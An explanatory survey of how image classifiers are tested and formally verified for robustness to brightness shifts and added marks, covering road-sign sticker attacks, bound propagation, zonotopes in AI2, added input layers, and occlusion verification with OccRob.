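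### How well the attacks carry over to other cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025. They tried to make four recent car models miss a stop sign or a 25 mph sign altogether. They rebuilt three published sticker attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. Because they could not inspect the cars' software, they designed the stickers on two publicly available detectors. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. The researchers drove past the sign three times for each combination.

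In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers never worked. In the other two, they worked on all three runs. Both involved the stop sign and the same car model, and one used Eykholt and colleagues' method. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attacks designed for one research model were tried on another. Some of that gap could come from the attacks having been rebuilt, since the original code was not public, but the rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were designed for.

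Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains part of the gap. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work throughout the approach. In Eykholt and colleagues' drive-by test, about 15% of the frames did not produce the intended label. If the classifier read even one of those frames correctly, a car with this kind of memory could store the stop sign.

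But the same memory makes it easier to fake a sign, because one false detection is enough. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design pictures that look like advertisements or graffiti but that a car recognizes as a traffic sign. These succeeded 97% of the time on the commercial systems of two leading car brands, which shows that laboratory attacks can carry over to real cars. They don't show how marks on a real sign affect recognition, though, because the printed picture replaces the sign entirely.

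The road-sign experiments therefore support testing for carefully designed marks more than for accidental ones, such as a stray drip of ink. Someone can also tamper with the training data so that the network responds to a particular mark, which then acts as a planted trigger.

### Few numbers to choose

A single number, *b*, describes a brightness shift, and in whole grey levels it has 511 possible values, from −255 to 255. A 3 by 3 pixel white dot can go in 26 × 26 = 676 positions. Combining every shift with every position gives 345,436 images, which an ordinary computer can quickly run through a small network. By comparison, letting each pixel of the simplified 7 change independently by up to 0.1 gave about 10¹¹⁰⁹ images.

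For these two changes, simple testing can therefore cover every storable image. A verifier is still useful if *b* may take any value between grey levels, and having only one variable makes a proof easier. Counterexamples are also easy to understand. An engineer learns more from "the label changes when the image is 20 grey levels brighter" than from a list of 784 slightly different pixels.

This advantage disappears when the mark's contents can vary. If each of the dot's nine pixels can take any of 256 grey levels, there are 256⁹ patterns for each position, or about 5 × 10²¹. The stop-sign stickers belong to this much larger set, since an optimiser chose their pattern. A classifier that withstands a white dot in all 676 positions could still fail on a patterned patch of the same size.

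### A small change everywhere or a large change in a few places

A brightness shift can change every pixel a little, while a dot changes a few pixels a lot. Classifiers A and B in the previous section each passed one of these tests and failed the other, so using both tests catches more kinds of failure than using two versions of one.

Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Nobody had yet broken this defence within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and changed only the background, which they defined as all pixels more than two steps away from any pixel brighter than 0.7. The digit stayed readable, but the network failed on every image. They also drew a line across the digit at a random angle and position. This needed no knowledge of the network and took a median of only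 six attempts to cause an error.

As with the dotted 7, a distance limit does not suit these images. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any limit wide enough to include the altered backgrounds would also include pictures of other digits.

Brightness changes and added dots leave many other image changes untested. Moving a digit one pixel to the right is barely visible, but it changes many edge pixels by large amounts, unlike a uniform brightness change or a small mark. Rotation, blur and thicker strokes also need their own tests.

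### Whether tests should follow realistic threats

Gilmer and colleagues mainly argue that security research should start from what a real attacker would do. Most of the defence papers they surveyed assume that an attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system where the attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and found none. For example, people who stream a boxing match illegally crop or refilm the video to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind the changes. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works against any classifier.

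The same reasoning applies to digits. Earlier work had suggested that a forger could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount. Gilmer and colleagues reply that cheque fraud already happens without this trick, and that a bank clerk who looked at the image would quickly reverse the payment. An attacker could also submit ordinary images until the classifier misreads one, which would take about 120 tries on average against the LeNet-5 version that gets 0.82% of the official test images wrong.

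Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of this and argues in the paper that a predictable error that an attacker can easily find and repeat matters more than the total number of errors. He also argues that research on small changes can be useful basic science. He and two colleagues had originally proposed small-change tests as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to other problems. The 2018 paper concludes that the best solutions had not carried over.

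Brightness tests hold up well against this criticism because brightness changes happen without an attacker. A camera used outdoors for years will be exposed to almost every light level in its normal range, so it makes sense to require the right label at all of them. Tests with added marks are harder to defend as a security measure, though they are more reasonable as tests for accidental damage. An attacker who can add a dot of 3 by 3 pixels can usually add a bigger one, so the size limit reflects what keeps the digit readable more than what an attacker can do.

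### The case for and against digits

Digit classifiers take little compute to test. Pei and colleagues' three LeNet networks had 52 to 268 neurons, while their ImageNet networks had 14,888 to 94,059. Their search reached its coverage target in about 7 seconds on a digit network and about 44 seconds on an ImageNet one. The difference in size matters more for verifiers, which have to account for every neuron that might switch on or off.

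High accuracy on unaltered digits also makes failures easier to interpret. LeNet-5 misclassifies about 1 test image in 100 before any change, so nearly all the failures after a change are due to the change. ResNet50, by contrast, misclassified about 14 in 100 of Hu and colleagues' original photographs. Anyone can also judge whether an altered digit is still a 7, while many ImageNet labels, such as dog breeds, require special knowledge.

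The main objection is that digits are unusually simple images. Most pixels are pure black, and most of the rest are close to white. Doubling the brightness of the simplified 7 changes nothing, because 0 stays at 0 and clipping keeps 1 at 1. The same change lowered ResNet50's accuracy on photographs by about 14 percentage points. A brightness shift does alter the digit, but a network can undo much of it by treating every pixel as either black or white.

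Every MNIST training image has a black background, so a brightened digit on grey is unlike any of them. A failure on such an image may therefore reflect the lack of grey backgrounds in training more than how well the network handles changes in light. A real digit reader could rescale each scan so that its darkest pixel becomes 0 and its lightest 1, which would remove most of the shift before the scan reached the network. The background also affects tests with added marks, because a white dot stands out more on plain black than among the many details in a photograph of a street.

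The DeepXplore search also found more disagreements on photographs than on digits. With the same settings and number of seeds, it found 1,969 to 1,996 for each of the three ImageNet networks, against 827 to 1,968 for the digit networks. Results on digits can therefore make classifiers look more robust to brightness changes than they are on photographs.

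## Stating and proving robustness to brightness changes

A brightness property needs a formula for how each pixel changes. Researchers use several formulas, which cover different images. A brightness shift adds the same amount *b* to every pixel and clips the result:

new pixel = min(max(*x* + *b*, 0), 1), for every *b* between −β and β

Here β is the largest permitted shift. Brightening and darkening affect a digit differently because of the clipping. Brightening the simplified 7 by 0.1 raises its 684 black background pixels to 0.1 and leaves the strokes at 1. Darkening it by 0.1 lowers the 100 stroke pixels to 0.9 and leaves the background at 0. The contrast between ink and background is 0.9 in both cases, but brightening changes almost seven times as many pixels.

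A classifier can be robust to brightness changes in one direction but not the other. Classifier B outputs 8 if the pixel values add up to more than 110, so it fails once brightening exceeds about 0.015, but no amount of darkening changes its output because darkening only lowers the total.

### Other formulas for brightness

Some researchers multiply the pixel values instead of adding to them, or do both, and they don't always use the same names for these operations. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) uses "brightness" for multiplying every pixel by a factor *k*, and "contrast" for multiplying by *k* and then adding a constant. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, also multiply and add, but they call the factor "contrast" and the constant "luminosity". Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness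 Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, define "contrast" as scaling each pixel's distance from a fixed mean value μ.

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) uses "brightening" in a different sense. Only pixels with values of at least 1 − δ may change, and each can rise by its own amount, up to a maximum of 1.

The table applies each formula to an "image" of three pixels, (0, 0.5, 0.95), and clips the results.

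| Formula | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shift, *x* + *b* | *b* = 0.1 | (0.1, 0.6, 1) |
| Scaling, *kx* | *k* = 1.2 | (0, 0.6, 1) |
| Contrast, μ + *c*(*x* − μ) | μ = 0.5, *c* = 1.2 | (0, 0.5, 1) |
| Gamma, *x* to the power *r* | *r* = 0.8 | (0, 0.57, 0.96) |
| AI2's brightening | δ = 0.1 | (0, 0.5, anything from 0.95 to 1) |
| Independent changes | limit of 0.1 | (0 to 0.1, 0.4 to 0.6, 0.85 to 1) |

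At these settings, only the shift and the independent changes turn a black background grey. Lowering the contrast would also do this, since a black pixel rises to 0.1 with μ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8. AI2's brightening leaves the simplified 7 unchanged, because the white pixels are already at 1 and the others are too dark to qualify. Real MNIST digits have some nearly white pixels that it can brighten.

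Gehr and colleagues based their property on the lighting changes in DeepXplore. They call it stronger because each pixel can change independently, which can represent light falling on only part of an image. But only the bright pixels can change, whereas DeepXplore's lighting changes also brighten the dark ones, so neither set of images contains the other. A classifier could pass AI2's test but fail when the whole background turns grey.

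### Why trying many values of *b* is not a proof

If a shift must be a whole number of grey levels, running the classifier on all 51 versions of an image within a limit of 0.1 shows whether it is robust to those shifts. This doesn't work if *b* can be any real number, as when a program brightens an image in memory and passes it to the network without rounding.

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) uses rotation to illustrate the problem. A network might make no mistakes at a million evenly spaced angles between 0 and 90 degrees but still fail somewhere between 30 and 30.00009 degrees.

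The same can happen with brightness. Suppose that for one image of a 7, the score for 7 exceeds the next-highest score by

|*b* − 0.0335| − 0.0002.

A network can compute this with two ReLUs, because |*z*| = ReLU(*z*) + ReLU(−*z*). The label changes when *b* is between 0.0333 and 0.0337, because the lead is negative there. Testing *b* in steps of 0.001 would miss this, since the lead is 0.0003 at both 0.033 and 0.034 and larger at every other tested value. Shifts by whole grey levels miss it too, because 8 and 9 levels are about 0.0314 and 0.0353. The classifier is therefore robust on every shifted image that an MNIST file can store, but not under all real-valued shifts.

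Tests can prove the property if the tester also knows a limit on how fast the lead can change. In this example, the lead never changes faster than *b* does. Between two tests 0.001 apart, it can fall at most 0.0005 below the nearer test result, so a lead above 0.0005 at every test would prove the property. The two leads of 0.0003 are too small for this. For a large network, the lowest limit that anyone can prove is usually much higher than the typical rate of change, so the tests would have to be extremely close together.

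### Tracking ranges through the network

Bound propagation handles all values of *b* at once. The verifier starts with limits on the inputs and calculates limits on the values in each layer in turn, ending with the scores.

Classifier A, which picks the brighter of two pixels, is small enough to check by hand. The reference image is (0.6, 0.5), which A labels 7, and *b* lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The simplest method keeps a separate interval for each value:

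- The score for 7 is between 0.5 and 0.7.
- The score for 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6.
- The difference is between 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

The difference might be negative, so the verifier returns "undecided". But a difference of −0.1 would require the first pixel to get darker while the second gets brighter, which a brightness shift cannot do. The intervals allow this case because they don't record that both pixels depend on the same *b*.

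A better method writes both scores in terms of *b* and subtracts them:

(0.6 + *b*) − (0.5 + *b*) = 0.1

The difference is 0.1 for every *b*, so the verifier has proved the property. The interval from −0.1 to 0.3 is the exact range of the difference when the two pixels change independently. Robustness to independent changes is a different property, which Classifier A fails.

ReLUs make this harder, because their output is not a straight-line function of *b*. For example, take a one-pixel image with the value 0.6 and a classifier with these scores:

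- score for 7 = 0.68 + 2 × ReLU(*x* − 0.65)
- score for 1 = *x*

After a shift, *x* is 0.6 + *b*, so the ReLU's input is *b* − 0.05, which is positive for some permitted shifts and negative for others. A fast verifier replaces the ReLU with linear bounds, the simplest of which is that its output is at least 0. This bound shows that the score for 7 minus the score for 1 is at least 0.08 − *b*. At *b* = 0.1 that is −0.02, so the bound neither proves nor disproves the property.

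The verifier can now split the range at *b* = 0.05. Below that value, the ReLU outputs 0 and the lead is 0.08 − *b*, which is at least 0.03. Above it, the ReLU outputs *b* − 0.05 and the lead is *b* − 0.02, which is also at least 0.03. The lead is positive in both halves, which proves that the label stays 7 for the full range.

An exact method is also available when only *b* varies. The graph of the lead over any other label is made of straight pieces, so its lowest point is at one end of the range or at a corner. The lead in this example has a single corner, at *b* = 0.05. Its values at −0.1, 0.05 and 0.1 are 0.18, 0.03 and 0.08. All three are positive, which proves robustness over the whole range. In the earlier example, the corner is at 0.0335, in the middle of the failure that evenly spaced tests missed. Large networks can have very many corners, though, and finding them all takes time.

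### Boxes and zonotopes in AI2

AI2 was an early verifier that applied these ideas to networks of a useful size. Gehr and colleagues call a set of separate intervals a box and the version with shared symbols a zonotope. In a zonotope, each value equals a constant plus fixed multiples of the symbols. Weighted sums keep this form exactly, so terms can cancel as they did for classifier A. At a ReLU that could be on or off, AI2 divides the zonotope in two, processes each part and covers the results with a new zonotope. The new zonotope may include values that no permitted image produces, so AI2 is an incomplete verifier.

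Their main example is a handwritten 8 with δ = 0.085, where 84 pixels are bright enough to change. If the computer stores each pixel as a 64-bit number, there are more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ possible images. Even with whole grey levels, the limit is 22⁸⁴, or almost 10¹¹³. A zonotope describes the whole set exactly, and AI2 proved in a single run that a convolutional network labels every image in it 8. (A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image.)

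Gehr and colleagues selected ten MNIST images and used six values of δ for each, from 0.001 to 0.085, which made 60 properties per network. For a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 11 of the 60 with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. It proved 45 when it could use up to 64 zonotopes at a time, which meant it did not have to merge the two sides of every ReLU.

The ten properties with the smallest δ, 0.001, inflate these totals. If the pixel values are grey levels divided by 255, the only value at or above 0.999 is 1, which cannot increase, so these properties cover only the reference images and even boxes can prove them. Without them, boxes proved 1 of the remaining 50 properties and zonotopes proved 33, which shows the advantage of shared symbols much more clearly than the published totals do.

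On the convolutional MNIST network, the analysis proved none of the properties with boxes once δ reached 0.025, but it proved 80% of them with zonotopes at both 0.025 and 0.045. Each run took at most a minute and a half. Runs on a larger convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, took up to an hour. The largest network in the study had about 53,000 neurons.

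Gehr and colleagues also compared AI2 with Reluplex, a complete verifier, giving each program an hour per property. On the nine-layer network, the 64-zonotope version of AI2 proved 45 properties and Reluplex proved none. On the network with six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 57 and Reluplex proved 3. Reluplex did find counterexamples to some properties on the nine-layer network. AI2 only searches for proofs, so the 15 properties it left undecided on that network could be true or false.

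### Making brightness an input

Most verifiers accept a separate range for each input and have no way to specify that all the pixels share one *b*. Researchers get around this by adding a layer at the start of the network that takes *b* as an input and calculates the shifted pixels from it.

Elboher and colleagues' version has an input for each original pixel and one more for *b*. The added layer computes *x* + *b* for each pixel and passes the results to the unchanged classifier. The verifier keeps the original pixels fixed and lets *b* range from −β to β. For an MNIST digit, the new network has 785 inputs, but only *b* varies. The verifier can also let the original pixels vary slightly, which tests noise and brightness together.

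Contrast needs a slightly different layer because *c* multiplies the pixel values, and verifiers generally can't handle the product of two varying quantities. Elboher and colleagues therefore write the pixel values into the layer as constants and leave *c* as the only input. This requires a new network for each image and rules out testing contrast and noise together.

Their layers don't include clipping. Mohapatra and colleagues add it with two ReLUs per pixel:

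clipped value = ReLU(*y*) − ReLU(*y* − 1)

If *y* is 1.05, this gives 1.05 − 0.05 = 1. If *y* is −0.1, it gives 0. Values between 0 and 1 stay the same. Since *y* can be (1 + *c*)*x* + *b*, where *c* is now the change in contrast, a single ReLU layer handles brightness and contrast together. Each digit image needs 1,568 extra ReLUs, but a verifier that already handles ReLUs needs no other changes.

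Clipping can change the result. If classifier A receives the image (0.95, 0.85) and pixel values aren't clipped, the first pixel stays 0.1 brighter than the second under any shift. With clipping, both pixels reach 1 when *b* is 0.15, and the scores are tied. A proof for unclipped images therefore doesn't cover the clipped ones.

Clipping also makes it more useful to split the range of *b*. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a verifier using straight-line limits certifies a set of images in one pass, the proof also covers every weighted average of those images. Without clipping, the average of two brightness-shifted versions of an image is another brightness-shifted version, but with clipping it may not be. At *b* = −0.1, the simplified 7 has a background of 0 and strokes of 0.9, and at *b* = 0.1 it has a background of 0.1 and strokes of 1. Their average has a background of 0.05 and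 strokes of 0.95, which no brightness shift produces.

A single pass therefore also has to prove the property for images that don't need checking, and it may fail because of them. Splitting the range at *b* = 0 avoids this problem for the simplified 7. Only the background changes above 0 and only the strokes change below 0, so the images in each half lie on a straight line.

### An early complete check on MNIST

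Kouvaros and Lomuscio used an added layer with a complete verifier based on linear constraints, like the one Tjeng and colleagues built. They tested a convolutional network with 1,481 nodes and 93% accuracy on 100 digits it labeled correctly, with a time limit of 200 seconds per digit. The verifier settled all 100 cases for four of the five combinations of ranges, taking an average of about 1 to 10 seconds per case, and settled 97 for the widest combination.

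The network was robust on only two digits in each of the first four tests, and on none in the last. The test with the smallest ranges used 0.01 to 0.03 and 0.99 to 1.01. If the first range is the added brightness and the second is the contrast factor, a brightening of at most eight grey levels and a contrast change of at most 1% were enough to change the label of 98 of the 100 digits. This would be surprising for a network with 93% accuracy.

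Two details in the paper might explain it. Kouvaros and Lomuscio define contrast first and brightness second, and if the ranges follow that order, the tests reduced contrast to between 1% and 3% and left the images almost blank. Their general method also includes a layer that lets each pixel's value change independently by a further amount, and they don't give that amount or say whether they switched the layer off for these tests. The results are good evidence that a complete verifier can quickly decide whether a small network is robust to brightness changes, but they only weakly support the claim that ordinary changes in light make that network misclassify images.

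### How much the added layer helps

Mohapatra and colleagues measured the benefit of the added layer directly in their tool, Semantify-NN. They tested changes in lightness, which is commonly used with hue and saturation to describe colours. A lightness of 0 is black and 1 is white. Changing the lightness of a grey pixel is the same as a brightness shift with clipping, but a coloured pixel also loses its colour as it approaches black or white.

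The experiment measured the largest change in lightness that each of three methods could prove safe. The first method computed the range of each pixel value separately and gave those ranges to an ordinary verifier. The second used the added layer, and the third also split the lightness range into smaller parts. The experiment then tested closely spaced lightness values to find the smallest change that caused a mistake. The table gives averages over 200 random test images.

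| Network | Separate pixel ranges | Added layer | Added layer and splitting | Mistake found at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six layers of 2,048 neurons | 0.00043 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.00096 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| Road signs, four layers of 256 neurons | 0.0025 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Same road-sign design, trained with altered images | 0.00268 | 0.148 | 0.362 | 0.398 |

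For the first network, robustness could be proved using separate ranges only up to 0.00043, about a ninth of one grey level. Adding the layer and splitting raised the proved limit for the same network nearly 570 times, to 0.244, or about 62 grey levels. Mistakes appeared at an average of 0.263, only about five grey levels above that limit.

Separate ranges do so badly because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the verifier has to cover every combination of them. Mohapatra and colleagues also tried giving different pixels ranges of different widths, but this raised the average limit to only 0.001. Splitting the range takes more time because the verifier has to run once for each part. They report that a few parts were enough for colour changes, but rotation required far more.

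Two features of the experiment make the classifiers look better than they are. Mohapatra and colleagues chose one wrong label at random for each image, so the limits apparently don't rule out every possible mistake. The CIFAR-10 networks were also only 60% to 70% accurate on unaltered photographs. Neither affects the comparison between methods much, because all the methods were tested on the same networks and images.

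### Brightness, contrast and noise on a runway classifier

Elboher and colleagues, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus, applied these methods to a prototype neural network that recognises objects on runways. It takes greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, cut from video filmed from taxiing aircraft, and labels each one as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or no object. It has about 8,000 ReLUs and labelled 1,145 of the 1,342 test images (85.3%) correctly. Airbus does not plan to use this version in its products.

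The team checked the correctly labeled images with Marabou, a complete verifier. They allowed up to 6.25 hours for each check and 80 hours for each image. The noise and brightness figures below cover the 1,097 images that Marabou finished within the 80-hour limit, and the contrast figures cover all 1,145. "Noise" means that each pixel changes independently.

| Change | Limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
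|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.3 | 1,013 | 84 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Contrast | 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

The network was robust to brightness shifts of up to 0.1 on 98% of the images. For noise of up to 0.05, half that size, the share was between 21% and 70%, depending on the undecided cases. Noise includes every uniform shift of the same size, so robustness to noise is at least as hard to achieve at the same limit, but the main finding is how large the difference is. A designer who tested this network only for noise might conclude that it cannot cope with small changes in light, but most of the counterexamples require some pixels to get brighter and others darker.

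Brightness was also easier to check than noise. Successful proofs took an average of 70 to 84 seconds for brightness alone, 315 seconds for noise of up to 0.05 and 1,887 seconds for noise of up to 0.1. No brightness check in the table was undecided, even with shifts of up to 0.5, ten times the smaller noise limit.

The results for large brightness shifts need care because the formula doesn't clip pixel values to the valid range. Elboher and colleagues give the mean pixel value as 0.2585, so subtracting 0.5 takes the average pixel to about −0.24. Clipping would turn much of such an image black and might make the aircraft unrecognisable. The unclipped image keeps all its contrast, so it may be easier for the network to classify than a real dark image. The figures for shifts of 0.1 are more useful because fewer pixels leave the valid range.

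The contrast results have a similar problem at the upper end. A limit of 0.9 lets *c* fall to 0.1, which removes nine-tenths of the contrast. People might also struggle to recognise many of the 901 counterexamples at that limit.

Elboher and colleagues needed fewer checks because larger limits include smaller ones. A proof for shifts of up to 0.3 also proves the property for 0.1 and 0.2, and a counterexample at 0.1 also counts at every higher limit. They inferred 59% of the results for brightness and noise this way, but still had to run the verifier 13,231 times.

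### Brightness verification since 2025

α,β-CROWN is now the leading general verifier. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), it won the VNN-COMP competition every year from 2021 to 2025. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how it works. It calculates a straight-line lower limit for the quantity that must stay positive, such as the lead of the correct label. If that limit falls below 0, it splits the input range and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these smaller ranges at once. This suits brightness well, because an added layer leaves only one or two input ranges to split, instead of hundreds of pixel ranges.

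*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports using α,β-CROWN to check two networks that steer a car from camera images: NvidiaNet, which was designed for driving, and ResNet18, a widely used image network whose standard version has about 11 million weights. Each check took less than a second. The researchers made the problem smaller by checking regions of a compressed description of the images instead of the pixels themselves.

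The team included brightness in these checks by randomly varying the brightness of its images, first between 80% and 120% of the original and then over wider ranges. In the tests with altered images, NvidiaNet failed one of the required properties at both the 80–120% and 60–140% settings, while ResNet18 did somewhat better. These results concern regions that represent many images. They don't prove that the network gives the same answer for every brightness of a single photograph, so the speed of these checks is not directly comparable with the runway study's.

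Engineers also use added layers in industrial systems. Some of the checks on a wildfire detector in *veriFIRE* (2026) place a fixed layer with a single varying number in front of the detector. For blur, the researchers trained a small network to draw a 5 by 5 pixel target from four numbers: its horizontal offset, vertical offset, blur spread and brightness. They did this because the verifier could not use the sensor manufacturer's exact blur formula directly. The network only approximates that formula, so a proof covers the approximate targets and not necessarily the exact ones.

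For larger networks, some researchers accept a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) tests large networks that label every pixel of an image, using medical scans and street scenes. It randomly selects pixels that are brighter than 150 out of 255 in every colour channel, then darkens each channel of each selected pixel by its own amount. As in AI2's property, bright pixels change independently and the others stay fixed, but here the bright pixels get darker instead of brighter. The guarantee holds for a stated share of the altered images with a stated level of confidence, so it allows rare failures.

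Whether researchers can verify a network's robustness to brightness changes depends on the permitted changes and the kind of guarantee as well as on the number of neurons, so there is no single size limit. AI2 handled about 53,000 neurons in 2018 when only nearly white pixels could change, and the 2025 driving study reached ResNet18 by checking a compressed description of the images. The computation required is still a reason to start small, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* notes that researchers often use MNIST first when they evaluate a verifier.

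## Stating and checking robustness to added marks

A property about added marks has to specify which pixels may change and what values they may take. If *M* is the set of marked pixels and *c* is the reference image, the altered image is:

new value of pixel *i* = *v*ᵢ if *i* is in *M*, and *c*ᵢ otherwise

The values *v*ᵢ lie between 0 and 1. Most research uses one of four families of marks:

| Family | Which pixels may change | Values they may take |
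|---|---|---|
| One pixel of a fixed colour | Any single pixel | One value, such as white |
| *k* pixels anywhere | Any *k* pixels, touching or not | One value, or any value from 0 to 1 |
| Patch of one colour | A square or rectangle in any position | The same value for the whole patch |
| Free patch | A square or rectangle in any position | A separate value for each pixel |

If the pixels may take any value, "up to *k* pixels anywhere" is the same as an L0 limit of *k*. The drip of ink in Albarghouthi's figure is a white patch, while the stop-sign stickers are closer to free patches.

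### Adding ink and erasing it

Many papers use "occlusion" for any patch that covers part of an image. When a digit is stored as white on black, a white patch adds ink and a black patch erases it. A grey patch can do both, because it lightens the background and dims the strokes.

A black patch on a black background changes nothing, so every classifier passes that test. This happens often with MNIST digits, which fit into a box of 20 by 20 pixels. If the box is in the middle of the image, a 3 by 3 patch lies completely outside it in 192 of its 676 positions. In many of the other positions, the patch is inside the box but misses the strokes. A classifier could therefore pass a test with black patches in all 676 positions and still misread a 7 with a white dot in the corner.

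White patches, by contrast, cannot break a stroke, and on the simplified 7 a white pixel changes nothing in 100 of the 784 positions. Black patches can also change the correct label, because a 7 that loses its horizontal stroke looks like a 1. Anyone reporting an "occlusion" result therefore needs to give the patch colour and say how the digits are stored.

### When trying every case is a proof

If the mark has a fixed colour and must line up with the pixels, the number of altered images is finite, and running the classifier on all of them proves or disproves the property without a verifier. A square patch with sides of *s* pixels fits into a digit image in (29 − *s*)² positions, which gives 784 for a single pixel and 676 for a 3 by 3 patch. All sizes from 1 to 28 together give only 7,714 patches.

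Mohapatra and colleagues used this method for occlusion, although their added layers could handle continuous changes such as brightness. They tried square patches of different sizes and positions on 200 random test images per network. On four MNIST networks, the average limit on the patch's side length was between 10.56 and 11.59 pixels, and each image took 0.44 to 0.71 seconds.

Each image has its own limit, so an average of 11 does not mean that every digit withstood an 11 by 11 patch. A few digits could fail with a very small patch while others withstand a much larger one. The paper doesn't give the patch's colour. An 11 by 11 patch covers 121 pixels, almost a third of the box that holds the digit, so a white one would often make the digit unreadable. The averages were much lower for colour images, at about 3.3 pixels for CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.7 for road signs. A black patch would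 help explain the gap, because it changes nothing on a digit's background but hides something almost anywhere on a photograph. If the patch was black, the MNIST figures measure resistance to erased strokes, not resistance to added dots.

If half a second was enough for all 7,714 patches, the computer classified about 15,000 images a second. The table uses that speed to estimate how long it would take to check one digit against white marks.

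| Marks on one digit | Altered images | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One white pixel | 784 | 0.05 seconds |
| One 3 by 3 white patch | 676 | 0.05 seconds |
| Two white pixels | 306,936 | 20 seconds |
| Three white pixels | 80,007,984 | 1.5 hours |
| Four white pixels | about 15.6 billion | 12 days |
| Five white pixels | about 2.4 trillion | 5 years |

Trying every pair of pixels is practical for one digit and would take about 57 hours for the whole test set. Trying every set of three is practical only for a small sample of digits, and sets of four or more need a different method.

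### Free grey values

As with brightness shifts, testing only a few values of a mark can miss failures in between. Suppose one pixel of a 7 takes the value *v*, and the score for 7 leads the highest other score by |*v* − 0.5| − 0.1. The lead is 0.4 for both a black and a white pixel, but it is negative when *v* is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the classifier misreads the digit only when the mark is a medium grey.

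A single pixel with 256 possible grey levels gives 200,704 combinations of position and value, which the same computer could check in about 13 seconds. But a 3 by 3 patch whose pixels can each take any grey level has 256⁹ patterns, far too many to try even in one position. If values between grey levels are allowed, even one pixel has infinitely many possible values. Both cases therefore need a verifier, even when the position is fixed.

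A tester can combine the two methods by going through the 676 positions one at a time and having a complete verifier check all the patterns at each position. Each check is usually much easier than one in which every pixel can change, because only nine of the 784 pixels vary.

### OccRob

Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, put the patch's position into the network instead, so that one check can cover many positions. As in the brightness methods, they add layers at the start that take a description of the change and produce the altered image. The inputs are the patch's coordinates and size. The added layers first work out how far the patch covers each row and each column, as a number from 0 to 1. They then combine the two for each pixel:

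coverage = ReLU(row coverage + column coverage − 1)

A pixel is fully covered only if its row and column are both fully covered. Its new value is *x* + coverage × (*v* − *x*), where *x* is the old value and *v* is the patch's colour.

This formula also allows the patch to sit between pixels. Guo and colleagues give the example of an image with two rows, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.72), and a black patch one pixel in size. When the patch is over the top right pixel, the 0.6 becomes 0. When it is halfway between the two rows, it covers half of each pixel in the right-hand column, and their values become 0.3 and 0.36. Checking only whole-pixel positions would miss that image, although a real drip of ink could easily fall across a pixel boundary.

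For a digit image, the layers for a single-colour patch add 952 ReLUs, more than many of the tested networks have. OccRob therefore splits the range of patch positions into smaller ranges before passing them to the verifier Marabou. It also tests the most likely wrong labels first and stops once it finds a counterexample. In tests with single-colour patches, it was up to 30 times faster than translating the problem directly into logical constraints. On the largest MNIST network, with 1,100 ReLUs, 98% of the direct method's queries timed out, compared with 2.6% of OccRob's.

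The main MNIST results are for patches whose pixels can each change by up to a limit ε. Guo and colleagues tested three networks, with accuracies of 96%, 98% and 99%, on the first 30 images in the dataset. The table shows how many of the 30 images had a counterexample with a 5 by 5 patch.

| Limit ε | 70 ReLUs | 600 ReLUs | 1,100 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 14 | 5 |
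| 0.4 | 21 | 22 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 25 | not given | 17 |

The 600-ReLU network was more accurate than the 70-ReLU network but failed on more images at all four limits they share. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a network handles these patches.

A limit of 0.5 covers only faint smudges, because it doesn't allow a black pixel to become white. Guo and colleagues also tested a limit of 1 with 2 by 2 patches, which allows a white dot. They found counterexamples for 7 of the 30 images on the smallest network and 5 on the largest. These are the most relevant results for the dotted 7, although some of the counterexamples might not be valid images, because the formula doesn't clip pixel values and a black pixel could go down to −1.

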